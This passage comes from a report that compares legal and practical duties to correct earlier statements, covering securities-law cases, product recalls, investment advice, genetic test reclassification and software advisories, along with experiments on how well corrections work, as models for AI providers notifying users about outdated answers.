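
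Alito made one exception, for announcements of a fundamental change in a company's course, such as a merger. After such an announcement, investors may reasonably assume that the company will tell them if the plan changes radically, for instance if the merger is no longer likely. Alito noted that the Third Circuit had recognised a possible duty to update in two earlier cases, both about takeovers. In *Greenfield v. Heublein Inc* (1984), the drinks company Heublein was the target of friendly and hostile bidders. The other case, from 1989, involved statements of intent by a group that had bid for Phillips Petroleum.

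Alito confined the exception to extreme changes in an event such as a takeover, merger or liquidation, and he denied that it would require a running account of the negotiations. The earlier cases give it little support, because the investors lost both. Heublein had never said anything that could create the duty. There was no evidence that the bidders for Phillips had changed their minds, and a specific regulation already required them to amend their filings when the facts materially changed. Alito acknowledged that the Seventh Circuit had recently suggested that even this limited duty might not exist. He left open whether a company that regularly updated its forecasts would have to keep doing so.

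### Quaker's debt ratio

Five months later, a different panel of Third Circuit judges allowed a claim that fits the exception poorly. In its October 1993 annual report, the food company Quaker Oats told shareholders that debt was 59% of its total capital and added, "For the future, our guideline will be in the upper-60 percent range." Quaker repeated the guideline in a quarterly filing that November and referred to it again in its September 1994 annual report, by which time debt had reached 68.8% of total capital.

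By August 1994 Quaker was pursuing a merger with the drinks company Snapple. In November it announced the deal, for $1.7 billion, all of it borrowed. Its debt rose from about $1 billion to $2.7 billion, and the ratio to about 80%. The shares lost about 10% of their value. Investors who had bought in the previous three months argued that Quaker must have known for some time that it could not keep to the guideline.

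The trial judge dismissed the lawsuit, reasoning that no reasonable investor would take a guideline as a binding limit. The Third Circuit reinstated the claim in *Weiner v. Quaker Oats Company* (1997), in an opinion by Judge Pollak. Because Quaker had stated the figure several times and had moved to the predicted range on schedule, a jury could find that investors reasonably expected Quaker to keep the ratio there or announce a significant change.

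Quaker also argued that a new guideline would have revealed the secret merger talks. Pollak was not persuaded, because the company had raised its guideline in 1993 for reasons unrelated to acquisitions and had then bought four businesses without the announcement revealing anything about them. Even if a new guideline had alerted shrewd investors, he wrote, it was for Congress, not the courts, to excuse companies from disclosures that are bad for business.

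Pollak did not rely on the exception for fundamental change, and a debt guideline is not a merger announcement. The guideline probably differs from Burlington's forecast in how much control the company had. Earnings depend on customers, competitors and the weather, while a company decides how much to borrow. Pollak hinted at this when he observed that the rise in debt was concrete and easy to foresee, and that the merger's effect on earnings was much less so. On that view, a company's statement about its own policy more readily creates a duty to update than its forecast of things it does not control.

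### A promise to stay private

The case with the largest known consequences for a single investor involved Stiefel Laboratories, a drug company that the Stiefel family had controlled since 1847 and whose shares did not trade on any exchange. In August 2007 the investment firm Blackstone bought a minority stake for $500 million, and the company told the public that it "will continue to be privately held" under the family's control. It told its employees much the same by email.

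Timothy Finnerty, a sales representative, lost his job in August 2008. He held shares through an employee plan and could require the company to buy them back at a set price. On January 6, 2009, he chose to sell at $16,469 a share. He did not know that the family had decided in November to try to sell the company, that the company's head had met the chief executive of the drug maker Sanofi-Aventis in December, or that the company had then hired bankers to advise on a deal. In April, GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay about $68,500 a share. A jury awarded Finnerty $1,502,484.90.

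In the Eleventh Circuit's *Finnerty v. Stiefel Laboratories, Inc.* (2014), Judge Anderson upheld the verdict. He adopted the Third Circuit's test of whether a statement remains alive, and he paid close attention to the audience. Stiefel employees had heard about the family's commitment to private ownership at almost every company meeting, so they could reasonably take the 2007 statement as an assurance that the company was not for sale. A stranger might have found the promise too vague to rely on, since it set no period and did not rule out a change of mind. In 1989, for example, the First Circuit had seen no conflict between a promise to run a subsidiary independently and a decision to merge it into its parent two years later.

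Anderson explicitly limited his ruling. Stiefel had to tell Finnerty that it was considering a sale before it bought his shares, but it did not have to reveal the talks with Sanofi-Aventis. He did not decide whether the company had to tell the public as soon as the talks became serious. The case therefore resembles *Wayport*, in which a fund bought shares directly from a former chief executive after its reassuring email had gone out of date. Stiefel knew who was relying on its statement, and it profited from Finnerty's mistake.

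Not every shareholder who cited the same announcement won. Burr & Forman's *Eleventh Circuit Interprets Rule 10b-5(b)* describes a lawsuit lost by Richard Fried, a former chief financial officer of Stiefel who also held shares in the employee plan. In 2016 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the trial judge's refusal to give the jury part of an instruction Fried had requested. Stiefel had separately asked the Supreme Court to decide whether Rule 10b-5 requires companies to update truthful statements at all. SCOTUSblog's *Stiefel Laboratories, Inc. v. Finnerty* (2015) records that the justices declined to hear the case on March 23, 2015, which left the decision in Finnerty's case in place without endorsing it.

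### Taking a statement back

Even where the duty exists, a company can end it without telling investors everything it knows. In the Quaker case, the chief executive said in August 1994 that he was confident that earnings would grow at least 7% in the coming year. Pollak thought this forecast might have supported a claim if Quaker had not revised it. In September, however, Quaker promised 7% growth "over time" in its annual report, with no deadline, and Pollak held that no careful investor could rely on the August forecast after that. The earnings claim therefore failed, even though Quaker had said nothing about Snapple.

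Stiefel tried the same defence and failed. A question-and-answer sheet for employees had said that senior managers were continuing to "evaluate all options" for the company's long-term finances. Anderson accepted that this could mean the company was open to offers. But the sentence followed a passage about Blackstone's exit in eight years, so the jury could take it to refer only to that exit and not to qualify the claim at issue.

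Sometimes a company has to withdraw a prediction outright. Authentidate had an agreement to be the preferred provider of the US Postal Service's electronic postmark, according to Day Pitney's *Second Circuit Clarifies Duty to Update Certain Disclosures* (2010). It predicted one September that certain metrics would change. In *Illinois State Board of Investment v. Authentidate Holding Corp* (2010), the Second Circuit held that Authentidate had a duty to alert the market when the change was not going to happen, and revived some of the claims. The decision is a summary order, a short ruling that does not bind later courts. Mondaq's *The Duty to Update Forward-Looking Statements* takes it as a warning against treating disclaimers as boilerplate.

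A cautious original statement can prevent the duty from arising. In *City of Edinburgh Council v. Pfizer* (2014), investors sued over announcements about an experimental Alzheimer's drug. The developers had warned against drawing conclusions before a trial was complete, and the Third Circuit did not require them to update their statements. A withdrawal or a warning reveals much less than a full explanation, which weakens the objection that updating would force companies to publish their secrets, though investors may still guess the reason for a sudden withdrawal.

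### The 1995 safe harbour

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, which Congress passed to discourage weak shareholder lawsuits, gives public companies a further defence. Its safe harbour protects them from private claims over many forward-looking statements. A company qualifies if it identifies the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could make the results differ, or if the shareholder cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false. The safe harbour does not cover some statements, including those made in an initial public offering.

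Mendelsohn and Brush point out that the safe harbour explicitly imposes no duty to update. The provision says only that nothing in that section creates such a duty, so it does not abolish one that comes from Rule 10b-5. Opponents of the duty can read the provision more broadly, as a sign that Congress disapproved of it, but the narrower reading is closer to the words and explains why courts have gone on discussing the duty since 1995. Opponents can also argue that protecting an honest forecast would achieve little if shareholders could sue over the company's later silence about it.

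The Act still makes the early decisions less useful as guides. The investors in the Polaroid, Time Warner, Burlington and Quaker cases all sued before it took effect, so none of those courts considered whether the safe harbour covered the statement. A company that made Burlington's forecast today could attach warnings to it, and a court might then never have to decide whether the forecast was still alive. However, the safe harbour does not cover statements of present fact or forecasts with empty warnings.

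### Orexigen's trial results

*Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics* (2018) shows how hard it can be to tell which duty applies. Orexigen sold an obesity drug, and a large trial was testing whether it harmed the heart. In March 2015 the company published results from the first 25% of the data, which suggested the drug might protect the heart. Results from 50% of the data no longer showed that benefit. Investors sued, and the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, allowed parts of their case to go ahead.

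Lawyers have disagreed about whether the decision recognised a duty to update. The early figures were an accurate count of what had happened to the patients up to that point. If they are treated as a historical fact, the later data did not make them false, and a requirement to publish those data would be a duty to update. But investors cared about the figures because of what they implied about the drug. If the drug never protected the heart, that implied claim was wrong from the beginning, and publishing the later data would be a correction, which even the Seventh Circuit requires. Orexigen's side asked the Supreme Court to review the case, and the Court declined in 2019.

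The same ambiguity arises whenever somebody publishes a provisional finding. Easterbrook's sharp distinction works well for an income figure or a letter from a regulator, because each has a date. It works less well for an inference from incomplete evidence, because the speaker may learn only later whether the inference was sound when made.

### Pure omissions and half-truths

The Supreme Court considered a related question in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil. The United Nations shipping agency had adopted a limit on sulphur in ships' fuel that would take effect in 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public reports. When the company announced in 2018 that customers were giving up storage space, its shares fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie's silence was fraud because an SEC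 regulation had required it to disclose the threat.

The Court unanimously disagreed. It distinguished a pure omission, in which a company says nothing on a subject, from a half-truth, in which what it says is misleading because of what it leaves out. Justice Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert. The part of Rule 10b-5 at issue covers only half-truths, even when another regulation requires the company to disclose the missing fact.

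The decision rules out any duty to update that does not depend on an earlier statement. It does not rule out the duty that Newman and Alito described, because that duty starts from something the company said. The justices expressly declined to decide what counts as "statements made" or when a statement is misleading as a half-truth, and the appeals courts differ on those points. In Kanne's view, a true statement from January cannot become a half-truth in June if the company has said nothing in between. *Macquarie* leaves courts in Chicago free to follow him and courts in New York free to follow Newman.

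### Porter's claim that the duty is a myth

The decisions most favorable to investors give some support to Porter's view that the general rules make a separate duty to update unnecessary. Stiefel bought Finnerty's shares while it had secret information about a sale, and companies that trade in their own shares must generally disclose such information or refrain from trading. Quaker referred to its debt guideline again in September 1994, when it was already pursuing Snapple, so a jury could have found that statement misleading when Quaker published it. Pollak suggested that the lawsuit might cover only people who bought after that date. He had introduced the question as whether companies have a duty to update their projections, "or at least not to repeat" them.

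*Time Warner* is harder for Porter to explain. The investors challenged only statements made before May 1, 1991, when the company allegedly began to consider the share sale seriously. The company did not repeat those statements in the following weeks, and the lawsuit did not depend on its trading in its own shares. The claim survived solely because the company stayed silent after the statements had become misleading. Porter could reply that Newman was applying the ordinary ban on misleading omissions, and Newman himself wrote that in such cases the questions of duty and materiality "coalesce".

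That reply makes the dispute partly, but not entirely, about labels. On the same facts, the Seventh Circuit would ask only whether Time Warner's executives believed what they said and had good reason to, and the investors would lose. The difference matters in the few cases where a company has made a specific statement about the future, has not repeated or qualified it, and is not trading in its own shares, and its next report is not yet due.

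## How other fields warn people after the fact, and how many they reach

Car makers, investment advisers, genetic testing laboratories and software publishers sometimes have to contact people about something they supplied earlier. They work under different rules from companies that issue shares, and some of them count how many people act on a warning. These counts give a rough idea of how many people might act on correction notices from AI providers.

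### The post-sale duty to warn

A seller sometimes learns that a product is dangerous only after people have bought it. The post-sale duty to warn can then require the seller to tell them. The American Law Institute, which also wrote the rule for parties to a business deal, described this duty in 1998 in section 10 of its Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. A business is liable for harm to persons or property if it failed to warn after the sale and a reasonable seller in its position would have done so. Section 10 expects a warning when four conditions hold together:

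1. The seller knows that the product is a substantial danger to people or property, or would know it after taking reasonable care.
2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know about the risk.
3. The seller can get a warning to them effectively, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The seller pays for the warning, and under the fourth condition courts weigh that burden against the danger. According to the official comments, the costs of finding and contacting users years after a sale are "often daunting," and courts should examine each case carefully.

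Section 10 is stricter in one respect than the duty to correct statements to investors, which starts only when the company discovers its error. Under section 10, a manufacturer that should have known of a danger can owe a warning even if it never looked into the accident reports, so it gains less by staying ignorant.

The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court decided *John A. Lewis vs. Ariens Company* (2001) on the second condition. In 1982 John Lewis bought a used snow blower from a friend's sister. Ariens had made it in 1966, and studies published in 1971 and 1975 had described accidents with snow blowers and recommended warnings. In 1988 Lewis slipped and lost four fingers in the blades. The trial judge ruled that Ariens should have warned him and awarded $410,000 under the state's law on unfair trade practices. The Supreme Judicial Court adopted section 10 but reversed the award. It reasoned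 that a warning sent in the 1970s would not have helped Lewis, who did not yet own the machine, and that by the 1980s he belonged to a group "too diffuse and too large" for a manufacturer to identify.

People who buy a product second-hand can sometimes still have a claim. Under the comments to section 10, a seller's duty to warn extends to anyone who can reduce the risk, and the Massachusetts Appeals Court had suggested that some dangers might be urgent and widespread enough to require a public warning through the internet and the press.

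The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court also said that sellers have to warn of substantial dangers but need not tell past buyers about safety improvements. Under a similar rule, the provider in variant (c) of the tax example, which replaced its model in May, would not have to write to everyone who used the old model just because it had released a better one. It would have to write only if it had some sign that the old answers were harmful.

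State courts disagree about the duty. By 2001 Iowa had also adopted section 10, and courts in Kansas, New York and North Dakota weighed similar factors. A federal appeals court had concluded that Nebraska would not impose the duty.

Section 10 probably would not help the user in the tax example in any jurisdiction, because a lost tax credit is neither an injury nor damage to property. It fits better when an assistant gives a dangerous answer about a drug dose or a gas appliance. Even then, a court would first have to treat the assistant as a product, as the EU's new product liability directive does with software.

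### Car recalls

US federal rules on car recalls leave less to judgement. When a manufacturer or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) determines that a vehicle has a safety defect, the manufacturer must notify owners by first-class mail within 60 days of filing its defect report. It must also offer a free repair. If the repair is not ready, the manufacturer sends an interim notice first and a second letter when it is.

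Car recalls are close to the best case for a warning system, because owners register their cars and the manufacturer pays all the costs. Even so, many recalled cars go unrepaired. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) analyses 3,297 recalls from 2010 to 2022, which covered 336 million vehicles. By the fifth quarter of reporting, major manufacturers had fixed about 61% of the vehicles they recalled. The annual rate was lowest in 2015, at 52%, and highest in 2022, at 69%.

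The car's age makes the biggest difference. For recalls issued from 2018 to 2022, the rate was 84% when the oldest vehicle involved was at most three years old, 63% when it was four to nine years old, and 34% when it was ten or older. NHTSA suggests that owners of newer cars return to the dealer for servicing and warranty work, while older cars change hands and drop out of the dealer's records. Lewis's snow blower is an extreme case of the same problem.

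Fewer vehicles also get fixed when the repair is delayed. Manufacturers that offered a repair within 60 days of reporting the defect fixed about 67% of the vehicles, while those that took a year or more fixed about 45%. The recall of Takata's air bags, which could explode, involved both old cars and a shortage of parts. Mercedes-Benz fixed 70% of the vehicles in its other recalls but only 12% of those with Takata air bags. Repair rates for the Takata recalls have risen considerably since 2018, after manufacturers did much more outreach and offered incentives.

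NHTSA tested nine possible predictors of how owners respond to a recall, including whether its description contained words such as "death", "fire" or "serious". The three best predictors were the age of the oldest vehicle, the manufacturer and the delay before a repair was available. This is only weak evidence that the danger of a defect makes little difference to owners' response, because the wording is a crude measure of danger, and even the notice for a misprinted tyre label may mention a crash.

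NHTSA's statistical model predicted the completion rate to within ten percentage points for only 61% of recalls. Much of the variation therefore has causes the model leaves out, perhaps including owners' incomes and where they live, which NHTSA does not record. NHTSA also cannot check the manufacturers' figures, including the number of vehicles they subtract as exported, stolen or scrapped.

NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* (2025) uses a later cut-off of eight quarters and reports rates from 0% to 100% for individual recalls. NHTSA warns against comparing them because parts shortages delay some repairs. It also notes that recalls do not expire, so the rates can keep rising. A faulty air bag remains dangerous until someone replaces it, so even a very late letter is worth sending. Much of the advice people get from AI systems, however, stops mattering once they have acted on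 it.

Vehicle manufacturers now fix some defects with software updates sent over the air, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office. These updates can save owners a trip to the dealer. An AI provider can similarly fix its model for everyone at once, but the update doesn't correct answers that users have already saved.

### Recalls of household products

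Shops rarely know who bought a household product, so the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which oversees recalls of these goods, depends heavily on press releases. The CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Transcripts* (2018) include a staff presentation on about 865 closed recall cases. Companies had corrected about 65% of all the items through refunds, repairs or replacements, including unsold stock in warehouses and shops, but about 6% of the items that consumers already had.

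The CPSC uses a separate notice, the recall alert, when a company can contact all or nearly all of its buyers by email, post or telephone. About half of the items were corrected after recall alerts, compared with 6% after press releases. *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (Williams, 2018), a summary by a CPSC compliance officer, calls direct notice the most effective method.

The difference is large, but the method of notice probably does not account for all of it, because companies that can reach every buyer tend to sell different products. For example, two recalls of wearable emergency-call transmitters, each covering roughly 200,000 units, had very high response rates. The companies had their customers' contact details, and the customers had an obvious reason to want a working device. Price also matters, as consumers responded for about 4% of products that cost less than $20 and about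 32% of those that cost $10,000 or more.

At the workshop Chuck Samuels, a lawyer with the firm Mintz Levin, argued that the CPSC was measuring the wrong thing by dividing the number of items corrected by the number sold, because many of the items sold are no longer in use. Some buyers throw the product away when they hear about the danger, and others repair it themselves or use it more carefully. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020) made a similar point about cheap products and recommended additional measures. An earlier CPSC report on 32 recalls supports the objection. On average, about 25% of the consumers thought to be using a recalled product contacted the company, much more than 6%, though the two sets of recalls are different.

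Other flaws push the figures up. Nancy Cowles of the advocacy group Kids in Danger pointed out that the CPSC had analysed only closed cases, and recalls with a poor response are more likely to stay open. The CPSC also counts a repair when a consumer asks for a repair kit, whether or not the consumer installs it. Reporting is also irregular. GAO found that only 61% of companies had filed more than three-quarters of their required monthly reports.

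Products that staff rated riskier had lower correction rates than those with little or no hazard. Together with NHTSA's results, this suggests that a warning system cannot count on people to respond in proportion to the danger. In three of the cases, people died after the company announced the recall.

### Investment advisers and brokers

Investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which the SEC explained in an interpretation in the Federal Register (2019). Part of that duty is to monitor whether earlier advice still suits the client, and its extent depends on what the client has agreed to and paid for. An adviser who manages a portfolio for a regular fee based on its value has a relatively extensive duty to monitor. One who writes a single financial plan for a one-time fee is unlikely to have any, unless the adviser and client have agreed otherwise.

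The SEC's examples resemble the tax case. If an adviser has an ongoing relationship with a client, a change in the relevant tax law could oblige the adviser to ask the client for new information, as could learning that the client has retired, married or divorced. Variant (b), in which the legislature lowers the income limit, is like the first example. Variant (d), in which the user gets a raise, is like the second if the adviser knows about the raise. A client who bought a one-time plan would hear nothing in either case.

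Brokers, who are paid to carry out trades, do not have to monitor customers' accounts unless they agree to. According to the SEC's guide for small firms, *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), a broker must act in a customer's best interest when making a recommendation, and the SEC judges this as of that moment, not in hindsight. If a broker agrees to monitor an account every quarter, for example, silence after a quarterly review counts as a recommendation to hold the investments, and the broker is responsible for it. A broker who reviews an account voluntarily, without an agreement, does not take on this obligation.

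A similar principle could apply to an AI system. If an assistant offers to tell a user when a tax rule changes, the user can reasonably take its silence to mean that nothing has changed, so the provider should be responsible if the assistant fails to notify them. Without such an offer, a single question to a free assistant looks like the one-time plan. A monthly subscription is harder to classify because the user pays regularly, as the adviser's client does, but for access to answers rather than supervision of their affairs.

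A duty to monitor can apply even when software manages the investments, since the SEC's interpretation applies in full to robo-advisers. Adviser and client can agree to limit the service, but a contract cannot remove the duty altogether, and a clause declaring that the adviser is not a fiduciary would be inconsistent with the law. The SEC also sees few, if any, circumstances in which an adviser could properly use a contract with an ordinary client to escape liability for claims that the law does not let the client waive.

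Tying the duty to payment means that someone pays for the monitoring, but people may rely just as heavily on advice they got free or bought once. The rules for brokers partly address this by requiring a broker to say in writing whether it will monitor the account. An AI provider could similarly state, at little cost, that it will not tell users if an answer goes out of date, though people may forget or ignore the statement.

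Car manufacturers report recall repairs to NHTSA every quarter, but the SEC's interpretation does not require investment advisers to report how often they went back to clients or what the clients then did. The SEC's rules therefore don't provide the data to calculate a completion rate.

### Genetic tests

A laboratory can change its interpretation of a genetic test after reporting the result. When it finds a variant, a difference from the usual DNA sequence, it classifies the variant as benign, likely benign, of uncertain significance, likely pathogenic or pathogenic. Pathogenic variants cause disease or raise the risk of it. As laboratories test more people and researchers publish more experiments, a laboratory may reclassify a variant and issue an amended report.

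A genetic variant reclassified from "uncertain" to "pathogenic" resembles Orexigen's early trial figures, because the laboratory accurately described the evidence it had, but the variant was harmful all along. A patient who found the first report reassuring has an urgent reason to hear about the second.

*Patient re-contact after revision of genomic test results* (David and colleagues, 2019), a statement from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, treats recontact as a responsibility shared by the laboratory, the clinician who ordered the test and the patient. It offers points to consider and does not set a binding standard. The responsibility is shared because the laboratory knows that the genetic variant has been reclassified, the clinician knows the patient's medical history, and only the patient can be sure of keeping an address current. But each may assume that another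 will act, and clinicians often cannot bill for time spent tracing former patients.

American courts have occasionally put the duty to warn patients on the clinician. In *Tresemer v. Barke* (1978), a California appeals court let a woman sue the doctor who had fitted her with a Dalkon Shield, the device at issue in the Robins securities case. She alleged that the doctor had later learned of its dangers and failed to warn her. The doctor knew who was using the device but had not made it.

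The largest study of how often genetic test results change is *Prevalence of Variant Reclassification Following Hereditary Cancer Genetic Testing* by Mersch and colleagues (2018). It covered 1.45 million people whom the US company Myriad Genetics had tested for inherited cancer risk between 2006 and 2016. Myriad issued nearly 60,000 amended reports. It had reported variants of uncertain significance 184,327 times and later reclassified 46,890 of those results, about 25%. It reclassified fewer than 1% of the variants it had first called pathogenic or likely pathogenic.

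Of the uncertain variants that Myriad reclassified, 91% turned out to be benign or probably benign. This was good news, but it could still matter to someone considering surgery. The median time to an amended report was just over a year for these variants and nearly two years for the much smaller group that turned out to be harmful.

The laboratory has two advantages over an AI provider. It records each variant in a standard notation, so it can find everyone who has the same one. It also labels some results uncertain, so it knows which are most likely to change. A language model's answer has no reliable label of this kind because, as Elbadry and colleagues found, the answer can be outdated even when the model's uncertainty is low.

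An amended report normally goes to the clinician who ordered the test. If the clinician has retired or the patient has moved, the report may not reach the patient. Mersch and colleagues counted the reports the laboratory issued, so their figures don't show how many patients heard the news or changed their treatment.

### Software

Software publishers have the most precise system for finding out who is affected. Most programs contain code that other people wrote, called dependencies, and a flaw in one popular dependency can affect thousands of programs. The publisher announces the flaw in a security advisory, which lists the affected versions and usually the version that fixes it. Each project keeps a file listing its dependencies, often with their exact versions. GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, automatically compares these files with the advisory and alerts the owner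 of any project with a match. Its Dependabot tool can also prepare the update as a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can review and accept.

Most of this has been a matter of custom. Publishers, many of them volunteers, write the fixes at their own expense. Developers who receive an alert have to spend time on the update, because it can break other parts of a program. Law has begun to play a larger part in Europe. From September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to inform affected users of flaws that attackers are actively exploiting.

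In *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests*, Alfadel and colleagues (2021) studied 2,904 JavaScript projects that used Dependabot. The tool prepares the code change for each security update, so developers mostly have to review and merge it. They accepted about 65% of these updates, often within a day. Car recalls reach a similar rate, but over months rather than days.

Developers accept fewer updates when a tool proposes every available one. Mirhosseini and Parnin (2017), in *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?*, examined 7,470 GitHub projects. Some used a service that opened a pull request whenever a dependency had a newer version, whether or not the old one had a security flaw. These projects upgraded 1.6 times as often as projects without such a tool, but developers accepted only about a third of the requests. Developers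 said they worried about breaking their programs and about the effort of making the changes.

The two studies looked at different tools and periods, so relevance may not explain all of the gap between 65% and a third. The gap is consistent with the idea that people act on notices more readily when each one concerns a real problem. Even a notice that matches the exact version may not concern a real problem, because a program can contain a flawed dependency without ever running the flawed part.

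### Where people were findable, and where notices failed

Every field that could reach people directly had a record linking them to the affected item before anyone discovered the problem. Car owners had registered their vehicles, laboratories had filed results by variant, and developers had listed their dependencies. Companies that sold household goods without such a record had to rely on press releases.

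It is hard to create a record of buyers after the sale. In *Recall Effectiveness* (2018), the CPSC asked companies whether they could find buyers through loyalty cards, payment data or product registration, what legal and privacy barriers they faced, and what direct notice costs. To warn buyers later, companies have to keep personal data about them, and some buyers would rather accept a lower chance of hearing about a defect.

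An AI provider often has a user's email address and saved conversation, which gives it much of the information that household-goods companies lack. But identifying whose answer was affected is harder for an AI provider than for a laboratory or GitHub. A laboratory can look for an exact variant and GitHub for an exact version number, while an assistant can word the claim that a user qualifies for a tax credit in many different ways.

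Notices also failed at different points:

- Car owners mostly get a letter, at least while their cars are new, but they have to take the car to a dealer.
- Buyers of household goods often never hear of the recall, and some who do decide that a cheap item is not worth the trouble.
- A revised genetic result has to pass through a clinician, who may no longer be in touch with the patient.
- Developers get more alerts than they want to deal with.

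A correction notice from an AI provider would go straight to the user, which would avoid the clinician problem, but it could still face the others. Users might be more likely to act on a notice than car owners are to act on a recall if they only had to read a sentence and postpone a payment, and less likely if they had to amend a tax return. Providers could also cause the developers' problem by sending a notice for every small change.

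### The missing comparison group

A completion rate is the share of people who acted after a warning. It does not show how many would have acted without one, and most of the records in these four fields include no unwarned group for comparison.

Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let attackers read private data from web servers, became public in April 2014. Some weeks later, researchers scanned the internet for servers that were still vulnerable. They emailed one group of operators immediately and a second group later. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric et al., 2014) reports that after about a week, 39.5% of the first group had fixed the flaw, compared with 26.8% of the second, which had not yet received an email.

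Judging by the second group, the emails added about 13 percentage points to the repair rate, and about two-thirds of the repairs counted in the 39.5% would probably have happened without them. Heartbleed had received heavy press coverage, so many operators already knew that they should check their servers.

The same calculation would give different results in other fields. Few car owners replace a faulty air bag inflator on their own, so the letters and the free repair probably account for most of the 61%. A patient is equally unlikely to discover alone that a laboratory has reclassified a variant. Tax rules are closer to Heartbleed. When a legislature lowers an income limit, newspapers report it, and the training provider or the tax form may mention it, so some users would find out without a notice. In variant (a), the assistant misread a rule that never changed, so there would be no news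 coverage and a notice from the AI provider would make more difference.

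## Experiments on whether corrections change what people believe and do

Experiments can provide the comparison group that most recall records lack, because researchers decide who receives a correction. Psychologists have run such experiments for decades, mostly with invented news stories. More recent experiments test how people respond to bad advice from an AI system.

### The continued influence effect

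People often keep using a claim in their reasoning after someone has retracted it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* describes the usual way to measure it. Participants read 10 to 15 statements in sequence about an unfolding event, such as a warehouse fire. An early statement suggests a cause, such as carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one retracts it. Participants then answer questions about what happened.

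*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* adds two comparison groups, one that reads the claim but no correction and one that never reads the claim. When asked what could have caused the explosions, people who read the correction mention the liquids less often than people who read only the claim, but often still more than people who never read the claim. The claim's remaining influence appears even in participants who remember the correction.

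*Enhancing misinformation correction* measured the opinions of the same 876 people three times. The average began at a neutral 4.08, rose to 4.82 after they read misinformation, and fell to 4.62 after they read a retraction, which undid about a quarter of the shift.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, disagree about how much misinformation still influences people after it is corrected. Walter and Tukachinsky's *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that a small influence remained (a correlation of −.05, where zero would mean none). Chan and Albarracín's *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (2023) combined 74 research reports covering 60,861 people and concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful.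 The effect was 0.19 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread), too small to distinguish from zero, and it fell to 0.11 after Chan and Albarracín fixed some coding mistakes.

That average mixed two opposite measurements. Some studies measured how much a correction reduced belief in a false claim, which counted as positive, while others measured how much belief remained, which counted as negative. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compares this to averaging the five pounds lost by a dieter who wanted to lose ten with the five pounds not lost, which gives zero even though the dieter is lighter. When Simmons separated the measurements, corrections reduced belief by 0.48 standard deviations and 0.39 remained. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) made the same objection.

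Chan and Albarracín (2025) replied that only 28% of the experiments reported both measurements, so pooling let them use far more data. They also found signs that researchers leave failed corrections unpublished, which would make corrections look more effective than they are. They estimate the effect of correction alone at 0.39 standard deviations, well below the 1.14 to 1.33 in a 2017 meta-analysis. Simmons advises against citing any of these averages because the underlying studies differ so much. Still, both sides now accept that corrections reduce belief in a false claim and that some of the belief usually survives.

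### What makes a correction work better

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from the source of the original misinformation. They worked less well when people had thought that source credible, had seen the claim several times, or were corrected long after first seeing it. A correction from an AI provider would have the advantage of coming from the original source, but the user probably trusted the assistant and may have read its answer months earlier.

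Corrections also work better when they include a replacement explanation. Someone who learns that flammable liquids did not start the fire has no cause left, and *Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* describes a theory that people would rather keep a discredited cause than have a gap in the story. A new cause, such as an electrical fault, fills the gap. In an influential 1994 experiment, giving people a new cause eliminated the influence of the discredited one, but later studies have mostly found that it only reduces that influence. The format of the correction seems to matter less. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments comparing several formats.

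*Retractions* (Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis, 2025) tested withdrawals without a story. A box holds one "truth" ball, which is either blue or yellow, and several "noise" balls, half of them blue and half yellow. Participants see the colour of each ball drawn, which then goes back into the box, and estimate the chance that the truth ball is blue. They then either see another draw or learn that an earlier ball was noise, which amounts to a retraction.

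If the box has four noise balls and the first draw is blue, the chance that the truth ball is blue rises from 50% to 60%. A yellow ball on the next draw should bring it back to 50%, and so should a retraction telling participants that the blue ball was noise. But on average, participants' beliefs moved about 50% less after a retraction than after an equivalent new draw.

The researchers think retractions are harder to process than new draws. A person can treat a yellow ball as evidence directly, but to use a retraction they must work out what the earlier ball had contributed. Participants took longer and made more mistakes after retractions. They did better when the retraction concerned the latest draw, since they could return to their previous estimate. The researchers deliberately designed the experiment to exclude forgetting and wishful thinking, which they expect to matter in many real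 settings.

These results suggest that people would find a correction notice easier to use if it gave them new evidence and a replacement explanation. For example, a notice could give the new income limit for a tax credit and explain that the household is above it, rather than offer a bare retraction such as "An earlier answer about the tax credit was wrong."

*Did he or didn't he?* reports mixed evidence on whether a withdrawn accusation keeps affecting people's impression of someone, possibly because the accusation is often an isolated fact and not part of a connected story. Much AI advice, such as a dose or a filing deadline, is isolated in the same way, and may be easier to correct than a claim that holds a story together, such as the cause of a warehouse fire. The advice is less isolated once the user has built a plan around it.

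### Notices to people who had already relied on a claim

Laboratory participants read a correction because it is part of the task, but a provider would have to reach people who have moved on. Two trials come closer to that situation because they involved researchers who had cited papers that journals later retracted.

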